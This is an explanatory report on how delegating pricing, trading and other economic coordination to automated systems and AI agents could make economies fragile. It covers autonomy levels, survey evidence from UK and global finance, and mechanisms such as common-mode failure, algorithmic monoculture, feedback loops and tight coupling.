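# Risks of Delegating Economic Coordination to Automated Systems

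## What it means to hand economic decisions to machines

Economic coordination is the setting of prices, the matching of buyers with sellers, and the allocation of money, goods and capacity among many parties. People once did nearly all of this work, but computer programs now do much of it. Firms have also begun to try out AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for example by placing an order. Delegation means giving a system authority to make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. Economists, engineers and regulators disagree about whether delegation makes an economy more fragile, more dependent on a few systems or harder for people to correct. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount arises because people use one word for several different things.

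### Three everyday examples

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share. Suppose the cheapest seller asks £10.02 for 300 shares and the next asks £10.03 for 500. A buyer now wants 400 shares and will pay up to £10.03. The exchange's program gives the buyer 300 shares at £10.02 and 100 at £10.03. This raises the latest price by a penny without anyone at the exchange judging what the share is worth.

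An electricity grid operator has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. In the simplest case, power plant owners offer to generate at a stated price, and software picks the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand. Suppose demand is 900 megawatts, and the offers are 300 megawatts of wind at £5 per megawatt-hour, 400 of nuclear at £20 and 500 of gas at £80. The software uses all the wind and nuclear power and takes the last 200 megawatts from gas. Real operators also have to stay within the limits of the power lines and allow for the time plants take to start.

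A retailer's software reads rivals' prices, stock levels and recent sales, and changes thousands of price labels overnight. The retailer doesn't intend to coordinate anyone, but its prices do so to some extent. When a bad harvest raises the price of coffee, shoppers buy less of it even if they haven't heard about the harvest. Economists since Mises and Hayek have valued prices because they combine scattered information in this way, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether prices will still do so once software does the buying.

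### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and AI agents

The exchange's matching program follows fixed rules. A person wrote every step, so anyone who can read the program can work out what it will do with a given set of orders. But reading one program alone doesn't show what will happen when it interacts with others. If two shops each run the rule "charge a penny less than the other, but never less than cost plus 5%", they will push each other's prices down to that minimum, even though neither rule states this as an aim.

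With an algorithm that learns from reward, the programmer chooses the goal and the program finds the price. It tries a price, observes the profit and revises its estimate of what that price earns:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed profit − old estimate)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the program learns. If the program estimates that a price of £2.00 will earn £500 a week, but it earns £600 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is £510. Over many rounds, the program comes to favour the prices that have earned the most. It needs no instructions on how to treat competitors, and Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent programs of this general type came to keep prices above the competitive level.

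Most current AI agents run on a language model. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a text, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer or that follow written principles. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an economist who needs a literature review. A search engine retrieves papers and leaves the reasoning to her, while an agent searches, evaluates what it finds, searches again and writes the report. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes the same shift in her speech *Agents of change*, from systems that produce content on request to systems that chain actions together.

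This flexibility also creates uncertainty, because a goal in ordinary language leaves a lot unsaid, just as a contract cannot cover every contingency. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. The term "agentic" is also used loosely. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) complains that vendors now apply it to older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy. Different kinds of system can also handle parts of the same transaction, as when an agent decides to sell a share and a fixed-rule program matches the order.

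### The ladder of delegation

Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Four levels are enough for economic decisions. The examples concern a shop's price for coffee.

| Rung | What people still do | Example |
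|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decide and act | The software suggests £3.80 and a manager changes the label, or does not |
| Action after approval | Accept or refuse each action | The software prepares the change, which takes effect when the manager clicks |
| Action within limits | Set the limits, monitor, deal with exceptions | The software sets any price from £3.50 to £4.20 |
| Broad autonomy | Watch, and at most switch the system off | An agent runs the coffee range: suppliers, prices and promotions |

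Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a finer scale that names the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Mills uses the same five names but defines the observer differently. In Mills, the observer sets limits in advance and steps in when the system exceeds them, whereas in Feng and colleagues the observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Anyone comparing claims about "fully autonomous" finance should check which definition applies. Few firms have reached the top level so far. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy.

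A system's place on the autonomy ladder is a choice. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability, since a very able agent that must ask before every action still sits low. They also distinguish it from the range of things an agent can do. A program that runs all day unwatched but can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy, even though it can do little. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add two properties of the task, which are whether anyone can undo the result and how easily anyone can check it. They would restrict an executed trade more tightly than a draft email because the trade is harder to undo.

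Systems can also gain autonomy without anyone deciding that they should. If a manager approves 400 price changes a day but has stopped reading them, the system is officially limited to action after approval. In practice it is closer to action within limits, except that nobody has set the limits. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver role.

A firm that delegates a decision to an automated system remains legally responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues count the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, but according to Legal 500, British regulators said in a joint statement in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation that deploys it.

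### Dependence, single points of failure and loss of oversight

People often treat these as one danger. An invented online grocer shows that they come apart.

A grocer's pricing system reprices 40,000 products every night. No staff could do that by hand, so the firm depends on the system. A firm is dependent when it can no longer do a task acceptably, or in time, without a particular system or supplier. But if the pricing system fails, the shop can keep selling at yesterday's prices. Each morning a manager reads a list of the largest changes, understands the reasons and can reverse any of them.

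At the checkout, a small program screens orders for fraud. Clerks did this job until last year and could do it again tomorrow with equally good results. But the checkout cannot proceed without a result from the program, and a programmer would need a day to add a bypass. The program is therefore a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time. The grocer does depend on the program for that day, but a bypass switch would fix the checkout, whereas the pricing problem requires a second supplier or a workforce that the grocer no longer has.

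An agent in the grocer's marketing department sends 9,000 personal discounts an hour. The grocer could drop the discounts with hardly any loss, and an outage would not interrupt its business. Yet nobody can explain why one customer got 30% off and her neighbour got nothing, and the firm cannot take back a discount once a customer has used it. Human oversight is people's practical ability to understand, stop, correct and reverse what a system does. Staff can switch this agent off, but no one has the information to know when to do so.

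Many firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey rated their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These firms depend on their suppliers, and some of them probably have a single point of failure. The usual protection is a fallback, a tested way to keep a service running when the automated system is unavailable. The FCA now expects firms to keep one, as The Paypers reported in *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

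Human oversight is limited by how many systems one person can supervise before fatigue and error set in, which Tomašev and colleagues compare to the number of workers a manager can handle. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants doubted firms could keep validating complex models by understanding their inner workings, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes. Breeden told a central banking forum in June 2026 that relying on a person to check every action of every agent "is unlikely to be realistic" (CNA, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

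### One system for everyone, or many that interact

The exchange and the electricity operator each run one central system that serves everybody. If that system stops, everyone who uses it has to stop too, but there is only one log to read, one operator to call and one switch to shut it off.

Repricing, by contrast, is spread across thousands of shops that each run their own program. When one program breaks down, its owner loses money while the rest carry on. Nobody can see the whole system or halt it. Trouble can arise even when every program works as its owner intended, as with the two shops that undercut each other.

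Having many separate systems protects an economy only so far as their mistakes differ. Hadfield and Koh state the condition for shopping agents. Prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes average out to zero and are independent of one another. Some standard statistics show how much hangs on independence. Let each of *N* agents misjudge its owner's wants by an error with standard deviation σ, and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

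σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

If each agent's error has a standard deviation of 10%, the average across 10,000 agents is off by about 0.1% when their errors are uncorrelated, but by about 5% when the correlation between them is 0.25. Adding another million agents barely reduces the 5% error.

Firms that look independent may rent the same model or buy the same data, so a market with many registered participants can have only a few that are independent in practice. Mills warns that shared models, datasets and infrastructure could produce correlated behaviour, where separate systems take similar actions at the same time without any of them malfunctioning, and common points of failure. A fault in the shared part then causes common-mode failure, the simultaneous breakdown of systems that seemed separate.

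### Why people delegate

Speed is the most obvious reason to hand economic decisions to machines. No person can match orders as fast as a modern exchange receives them, and a grid operator cannot wait for people to meet and decide. Speed also worries regulators. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu of the FCA named "the ability for something to be done at pace" as the main source of new risk.

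Delegation could also make markets cheaper to use. Shahidi and colleagues start from Ronald Coase's idea that the costs of using markets, such as learning prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers, explain much of how firms and markets are organised. Agents could do this work very cheaply. They argue that people will use agents where the agents decide better than they would, and also where they decide slightly worse but save enough effort. Agents may also do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Someone with £2,000 in savings gains £20 a year from one extra percentage point of interest, which will not cover an adviser's fee but might easily cover the cost of running a program. Mills sees room for such gains in Britain, where 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. These figures indicate the size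 of the need but do not show that AI will meet it.

Field evidence already supports some benefits. Shahidi and colleagues cite a large study in which job seekers interviewed by AI went on to do better than those interviewed by a human, and another in which algorithmic help with application essays raised hiring rates significantly.

Consistency is a good reason to delegate decisions to fixed rules, which treat like cases alike at any hour. It is a weaker reason to delegate them to language models, which Mills notes may give different answers to similar questions. A lender that uses one may have to explain why it treated two similar customers differently.

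Competition pushes firms to automate even when they might prefer to wait. A shop that reprices weekly will lose customers to one that reprices hourly. Choices that make sense individually can then leave everyone worse off. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which software has made so easy to send that many firms now receive several times as many as before, congesting the labour market.

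None of this requires anyone to be careless. People making these decisions without automation are not always attentive or expert either. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. This applies to both gains and losses. A fair comparison sets the automated system and the people around it against what those people managed before.

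### The kinds of evidence

Surveys can establish how many firms use a kind of system and roughly how much they delegate to it. The results depend on how respondents understand the terms and on who replies. The 2026 British survey had 196 respondents, 105 of whom answered in full, and Legal 500 cautions that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector. Counting agents also does not show whether a market that contains them is more fragile.

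In a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves, and people cannot perfectly distinguish sound machines from those that copy themselves too fast. In every stable outcome, human consumption falls to zero. This result follows from the model's assumptions and does not show how likely a real economy is to resemble them.

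Case reports on crashes, blackouts and faulty payment systems reconstruct real events, sometimes second by second. But investigators write them only after something has gone wrong, and not for the thousands of days when the systems work. The reports alone therefore cannot show how often the systems fail, or that people would have done better.

Experiments allow a comparison because a researcher can run the same market with and without a given feature. But experimental markets are simpler than real ones, and results on AI agents go out of date quickly. Hadfield and Koh cite a test of economic reasoning in strategic settings in which the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing. Developers have since replaced that model several times, so the score is no guide to current agents. Studies of people supervising automation stay relevant longer because people change less than models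 do. However, much of that work comes from aviation and medicine, and applying it to a trading desk or a credit department assumes that the findings carry over.

A persuasive case that delegation makes a market fragile therefore needs a mechanism that works in a model or a laboratory, a record of the same mechanism in a real market, and some idea of how often that market runs without trouble, which is usually the hardest of the three to find.

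## Surveys of how much has been handed over

Financial firms say they have given AI agents plenty of work but little authority. Much of the British evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% use AI. Among the 105 that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

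The regulators also asked what firms allow their agents to do. Firms could give more than one answer, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agents do | Share of full responses | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
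| Act with broad autonomy: start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The last figure rests on about two firms. Even if the 105 had been a random sample, two positive answers would be consistent with a true share between about 0.2% and 7%. The percentage also counts a small lender the same as a global bank. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the highly material ones (those with a large impact on the business). If either of the two firms is among those ten, 2% could greatly understate how much depends on its agents.

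The 46% figure matters more for delegation, because an agent that acts within predefined rules is on the third rung of the autonomy ladder. Nearly half of the firms have at least one agent at that level, although mostly not for decisions that move money. DIGIT reports that office productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and that 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to do so in the coming year.

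None of this measures how much financial work runs without people, because agents are only the newest kind of automation. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered all kinds of AI and found some automated decision-making in 55% of use cases. The most common technique then was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction and does not involve language models. An exchange's order-matching program would probably not count as AI in either edition.

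### Why the trend is hard to read

The 86% of firms using AI compares with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Legal 500 warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, so the increase of 11 percentage points in two years may not reflect an equal rise in adoption.

A change in who responds can produce a rise of this size by itself. In 2024, the Bank of England found that 95% of insurers used AI but only 57% of financial market infrastructure firms, such as exchanges and payment systems. A survey of equal numbers of each would show 76% of firms using AI. If the next survey had three insurers for every infrastructure firm, it would show about 86%, even if no firm had changed its use of AI. The real samples were more varied, and adoption very probably did rise, but the size of that rise can't be worked out from the two reported percentages.

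The growth of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is similarly hard to measure. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026, but the 2024 figure, 17% of use cases, is for "foundation models", large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. The two categories overlap heavily but are not the same.

An apparent lack of change can also mislead. In 2024, 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making, and in 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. The first figure is a share of systems and the second a share of firms. If ten firms each ran 50 systems and let one of them decide alone, 2% of the systems would be autonomous, but every firm would have an autonomous system.

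Measured adoption also depends on which firms a survey reaches. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with about 75% in the regulators' survey a few months earlier. According to the plan, firm size partly explains the gap, since large firms across the economy had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. Both figures could be right for the firms surveyed.

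### Different surveys, different agents

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports much more activity. The centre surveyed 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the financial firms, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, and 23% had moved beyond pilots. Financial technology companies were more likely than traditional institutions to be at least piloting it (57% to 45%), but the shares that had moved beyond pilots were nearly equal, at 25% and 23%.

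Cambridge's scale measures how widely a firm has deployed the technology, regardless of how much authority the agents have. A bank that has given all its staff an agent for drafting memos would rank above a bank that is testing one agent with permission to move customers' money.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer its survey, which was voluntary and distributed through partner networks and LinkedIn. Respondents also assessed themselves. The researchers note that where firms reported higher profits from AI, the people completing the survey were probably the ones promoting it inside their firms. Their enthusiasm could also inflate answers about agents.

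Asset managers report much less delegation. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech in Frankfurt that 5% of them had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The figure comes from a 2026 survey that The Brussels Times did not name in its report on the speech. Because it includes partial autonomy and recommendations, the share of managers who let AI trade entirely alone is at most 5% and probably lower. Lagarde also said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. Banks and asset managers are different businesses, but the contrast fits the British pattern, in which many firms use AI but give it limited authority.

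CIO Dive reports that a third organisation, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, found agents at 62% of financial firms and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all firms had autonomous agents, compared with 2% in Britain. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of autonomy. If acting within predefined rules counts, the British figure rises to 46%.

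The word "agent" is used just as loosely. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that Simon Bullers, the Bank of England's chief technology officer, said the Bank has 2,000 agents across its 5,800 employees and expects 5,000. The current total is more than one agent for every three employees, but it is weak evidence that the Bank has handed over more of its decisions than the firms it supervises. Such a count can include anything from a tool that summarises documents to a program that acts across several systems.

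Even with a precise definition, a survey would measure only the authority a firm believes it has given, since a manager who rubber-stamps every recommendation will still report that people make the decisions. Firms may not notice how much authority their systems have in practice. In the British survey, 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only about half monitored their systems continuously, and about half reviewed them periodically.

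### Use, willingness and worry

Surveys of opinion often appear beside these figures, but they measure something else. For a report published on 13 November 2026, the Federal Reserve asked its contacts about threats to financial stability, and 87% named AI as a salient risk. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists their concerns as cyberattacks, complicated borrowing to finance AI, and disappointing AI profits that could bring down share prices. All three could happen even if no bank let an agent make a decision. The survey therefore shows that people in finance are worried about AI, but it gives very little evidence of how much they have delegated to it.

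British firms have similar concerns. DIGIT reports that 57% of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. These ratings don't measure how much firms have handed over to AI, because a firm can fear attackers who use AI without giving AI any authority.

In the Cambridge survey, loss of human oversight worried 55% of financial firms, and 60% of the traditional institutions among them, but only 42% of regulators. Concentration of supply worried more regulators (43%) than firms (28%). Perhaps each group worries most about what it can see, since a bank can watch its own staff stop checking the system's output and a regulator can see many banks buying from the same company. These percentages do not estimate how likely either harm is.

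For *The Mills Review*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 bank customers in April 2026. A fifth said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals set in advance, which *FCA publishes landmark review into impact of AI on retail financial services* equates to 11 million adults. This figure measures willingness rather than use, and respondents were predicting how they would act with a kind of system they may never have used. They also expressed concerns about trust and control.

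### Agents that come from outside

When regulators ask a bank about its agents, the bank describes the ones it runs, which leaves out any that its customers use. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a conference in Milan on 16 November 2026 that large banks were already encountering AI agents that tried to carry out transactions in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine or that the account holders had consented. Barr did not name the banks or say how many incidents there had been, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

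His account is second-hand, but it comes from a supervisor to whom banks report, so it is good evidence that such attempts happen. It does not show how common they are, or how many of the agents were fraudulent rather than doing what a customer had asked. A count by the banks would probably be too low, since an agent that logs in with the customer's own password might look like the customer.

This gap in the surveys could matter a good deal. Barr also argued that many similar agents moving deposits at once could empty a bank within minutes. A survey in which every bank truthfully reported having no autonomous agents would miss that danger.

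### The rest of the economy

For other industries, the equivalent figures would be the shares of firms that let software choose suppliers, place orders or move stock. General surveys of AI adoption are a poor substitute, because an adoption rate counts a wholesaler whose manager drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one whose AI agent reorders stock. The British government's survey of early 2025 found that 16% of firms across the economy had adopted AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers more topics, including which business areas use AI, how often, and how much firms spend on it.

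Payment records offer a more direct measure, because they don't rely on firms' descriptions of themselves. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* cites reports by Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, of more than 138 million payments triggered by AI systems through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. But most of these payments were tiny sums for computing power or access to AI models, and one program can make many of them. Buying a fraction of a penny's worth of computing is also very different from negotiating a supermarket's milk contract. Neither adoption rates nor payment counts measure the share of ordinary purchasing that agents control, so it would be unwise to apply the 2% from British finance to shops, factories or supply chains.

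### Suppliers, and the suppliers behind them

The British survey gives firmer evidence about who provides the technology. Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of reported AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among highly material systems, their share was 53%, up from 35%. The changes call for the same caution as the rise in adoption, but the 2026 figures alone show that participating firms buy in more than half of the AI systems that matter most to them.

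Firms also understand third-party systems less well than their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500. A contract can entitle a bank to compensation when a system fails, but it doesn't help the bank's staff find the fault or do the work in the meantime.

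Switching suppliers is harder for a firm when there are few to choose from. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships, and the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54%. In 2024 the Bank of England put the top three at 73% of named cloud providers and 44% of named model providers. These are shares of relationships, not of work done, so a trial account at a small insurer can count as much as the system that screens every payment at a large bank.

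The Cambridge survey found that financial firms worldwide use the same few model suppliers. OpenAI supplied 76% of the surveyed firms and Google 57%, so many firms must use both. A second supplier protects a firm if it can take over the first one's tasks, but it does not help much if the firm uses one for its call centre and the other to screen for fraud.

Real concentration may be higher than any of these figures because firms usually name only the companies they pay. Suppose a bank buys a customer chatbot, a fraud detector and a document reader from three vendors that all use the same language model. The bank will report three suppliers, but one fault in the model can disable all three products, and the bank may not know that they share a model.

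Firms seem to recognise the problem. In February, members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), which the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair, said they had little view of how suppliers' models work or when they will change, and that vendors often introduce updates at short notice. They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk, and added that systems built on different models could still fail together if they share other components. The group has begun to look for ways to make the whole supply chain more visible, from AI models down to data, cloud services and hardware.

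## Theory: how automation can make an economy fragile

Many financial firms rent the same few AI models, but surveys can't show whether this makes the financial system fragile. An economy is fragile when a small shock has disproportionately large effects. Automation could make an economy fragile in four ways. In common-mode failure, a component that many systems share fails. In correlated behaviour, separate systems act alike. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input. In tight coupling, a fault spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Real crises usually combine these mechanisms, but it is useful to distinguish them because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

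### Common-mode failure

Suppose 100 lenders each run their own credit model, and each model has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. Now suppose 50 of the lenders share one rented model, which has the same 1% chance of error, while the other 50 keep their own.

| | 100 separate models | 50 lenders share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lenders in error per day | 1 | 1 |
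| Days with no errors at all | 37% | 60% |
| Days when ten or more lenders err together | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 100 |

Sharing doesn't change the average, but it concentrates the errors on a few very bad days. Ordinary days then have fewer errors, so a supervisor who counted trouble-free days would conclude that sharing had made the system safer.

A more accurate shared model only partly solves the problem. If it errs on one day in a thousand, the average number of errors falls to 0.55 a day. But ten or more lenders still err together about once in a thousand days, roughly 13,000 times as often as with separate models. The harm depends on whether other lenders can step in. The remaining 50 lenders may be able to take good borrowers whom the shared model rejects, but if the model screens payments, customers may have no alternative that day.

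Firms often cannot tell which column of the table they are in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it and a bank uses it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how it will be used, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so a bank could check every supplier separately and still miss them.

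### Correlated behaviour

Shared software can do harm even when it works as designed. Gambacorta, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, expects herding when a few companies supply most AI, because their customers will rely on the same models, data and algorithms.

The best-known theoretical result comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own staff or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while their staffs make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

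A small example shows what can go wrong. Let three applicants be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for staff and 2.15 for the algorithm, staff put the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

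| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 61.7 each, although they would have got 62.1 each if both had relied on their staff. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second, because it has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its first choice would often still be available if it had its own ranking.

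Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own staff. As the algorithm improves, that firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as a firm that uses staff against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, such a firm does worse than it would if its rival also used staff. A slight further improvement makes both firms choose the algorithm, and both are still worse off than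 if they had both used staff.

The theorem shows that, however accurate the staff are, some better algorithm has this effect. Not every better algorithm does, and if the improvement is large enough, both firms gain from sharing. Whether the theorem's conditions hold depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, but in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing has no effect. In one simulation with 15 applicants, a firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

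The losses that Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are modest. In one example with two firms, the loss is about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm averages 0.551 instead of 0.552. A follow-up paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), allows any number of firms and sources of advice. It shows that when no firm can gain by switching its source, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve.

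Their argument splits the people whom firms would hire under the best arrangement into two groups, those who would already have gone to a firm earlier in the queue and those who would still be available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the arrangement's value, the market captures that half because some firm has hired each of them. Otherwise, the second group accounts for more than half, and firms could get at least that much by switching to the sources they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

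A guarantee of half is weak, because an economy could lose 40% of the value of its hiring and still satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only if each source is at least as likely to put any two applicants in the right order as in the wrong one. Otherwise, the loss has no limit. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that no hire has negative value, which fits some jobs but not lending, where a bad loan costs the bank money.

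Averages also hide what happens to individuals. Suppose ten lenders each refuse a sound applicant 10% of the time. The chance that all ten refuse her is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they all use the same model.

### Feedback loops

When a share price falls, some holders sell, and their sales push the price down further. Suppose each 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of *k*%. An initial shock of *s*% leads to a second fall of *ks*, a third of *k*²*s*, and so on. For *k* below 1, the total is

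*s* + *ks* + *k*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *k*)

A 2% shock becomes a 4% fall when *k* is 0.5 and a 20% fall when *k* is 0.9. The total fall is most sensitive to *k* when *k* is high. Raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.15 adds about a tenth of a percentage point, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall to 40%. If *k* reaches 1, the series has no finite total, and prices keep falling until something outside the loop intervenes, such as new buyers or a halt in trading.

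Borrowing is one of the main things that raise *k*. If a fund invests £100 million of its own money and £400 million of borrowed money in shares, a 1% fall in share prices costs it £5 million and reduces its own money to £95 million. If its lenders let it hold shares worth at most five times its own money, its limit is now £475 million. It holds £495 million, so it must sell £20 million. If ten such funds sell £200 million between them and this lowers prices by another 0.5%, *k* is 0.5. According to TNOnline's *Fed*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned that heavy borrowing by hedge funds could set off rapid, cascading sales.

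The arithmetic is the same if fund managers phone their orders to a broker. One way automation can change the outcome is by raising *k*, which happens if more funds sell on the same signal. Barr raised a version of this concern in February 2025, saying that agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies and feed bubbles and crashes (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*).

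Automation also shortens each round of selling. With *k* at 0.9, nine-tenths of the fall takes 22 rounds. That is about a month if each round takes a trading day, and less than half a minute if each takes a second. The price falls by 20% either way, but in a month people can find out what is happening and buy. Automated selling contributed to the stock market crashes of 1987 and 2010. Real crashes don't follow the formula exactly, partly because *k* is unlikely to stay constant, since low prices may attract buyers or frighten them off.

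### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another without a pause and in a fixed order, with little spare stock and few substitutes. Complexity allows several small faults to combine into a failure that nobody recognises, and tight coupling allows the failure to spread while people are still working out what it is. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

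His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling.

Something similar could happen in a supply chain if, for example, a supermarket's software records a delivery of 100 crates of milk as 10. A clerk who places the orders each evening will probably notice that the stockroom is full. But if an agent places them, it might order more milk at once, leading the dairy's agent to divert a lorry from another shop and that shop's agent to buy elsewhere at a higher price. The mistake would then have reached three businesses before a clerk would have had a chance to notice it. A spare day's stock or an overnight delay would contain the mistake, but firms automate partly to save on stock and time.

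Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central rules that everyone obeys immediately, and he thought an organisation could not easily have both.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of air traffic control, American aircraft carriers and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organisations", as they called them, had few serious accidents even though their work was dangerous and tightly coupled. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. They also credited the practice of giving authority in an emergency to whoever knows most, as on a carrier, where even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

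Neither side won the argument outright. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its studies can't show how often others with the same habits fail. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) described a series of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, whose safety record had seemed excellent. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because his supporters can always put a long run without accidents down to luck.

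The Berkeley reply seems stronger for economic systems run by one organisation. Like an aircraft carrier, a stock exchange or grid operator can train its staff, rehearse failures and give someone the power to stop everything. No one is in charge of a market of competing firms, and the firms have commercial reasons not to disclose their near-misses.

### Bank runs at the speed of software

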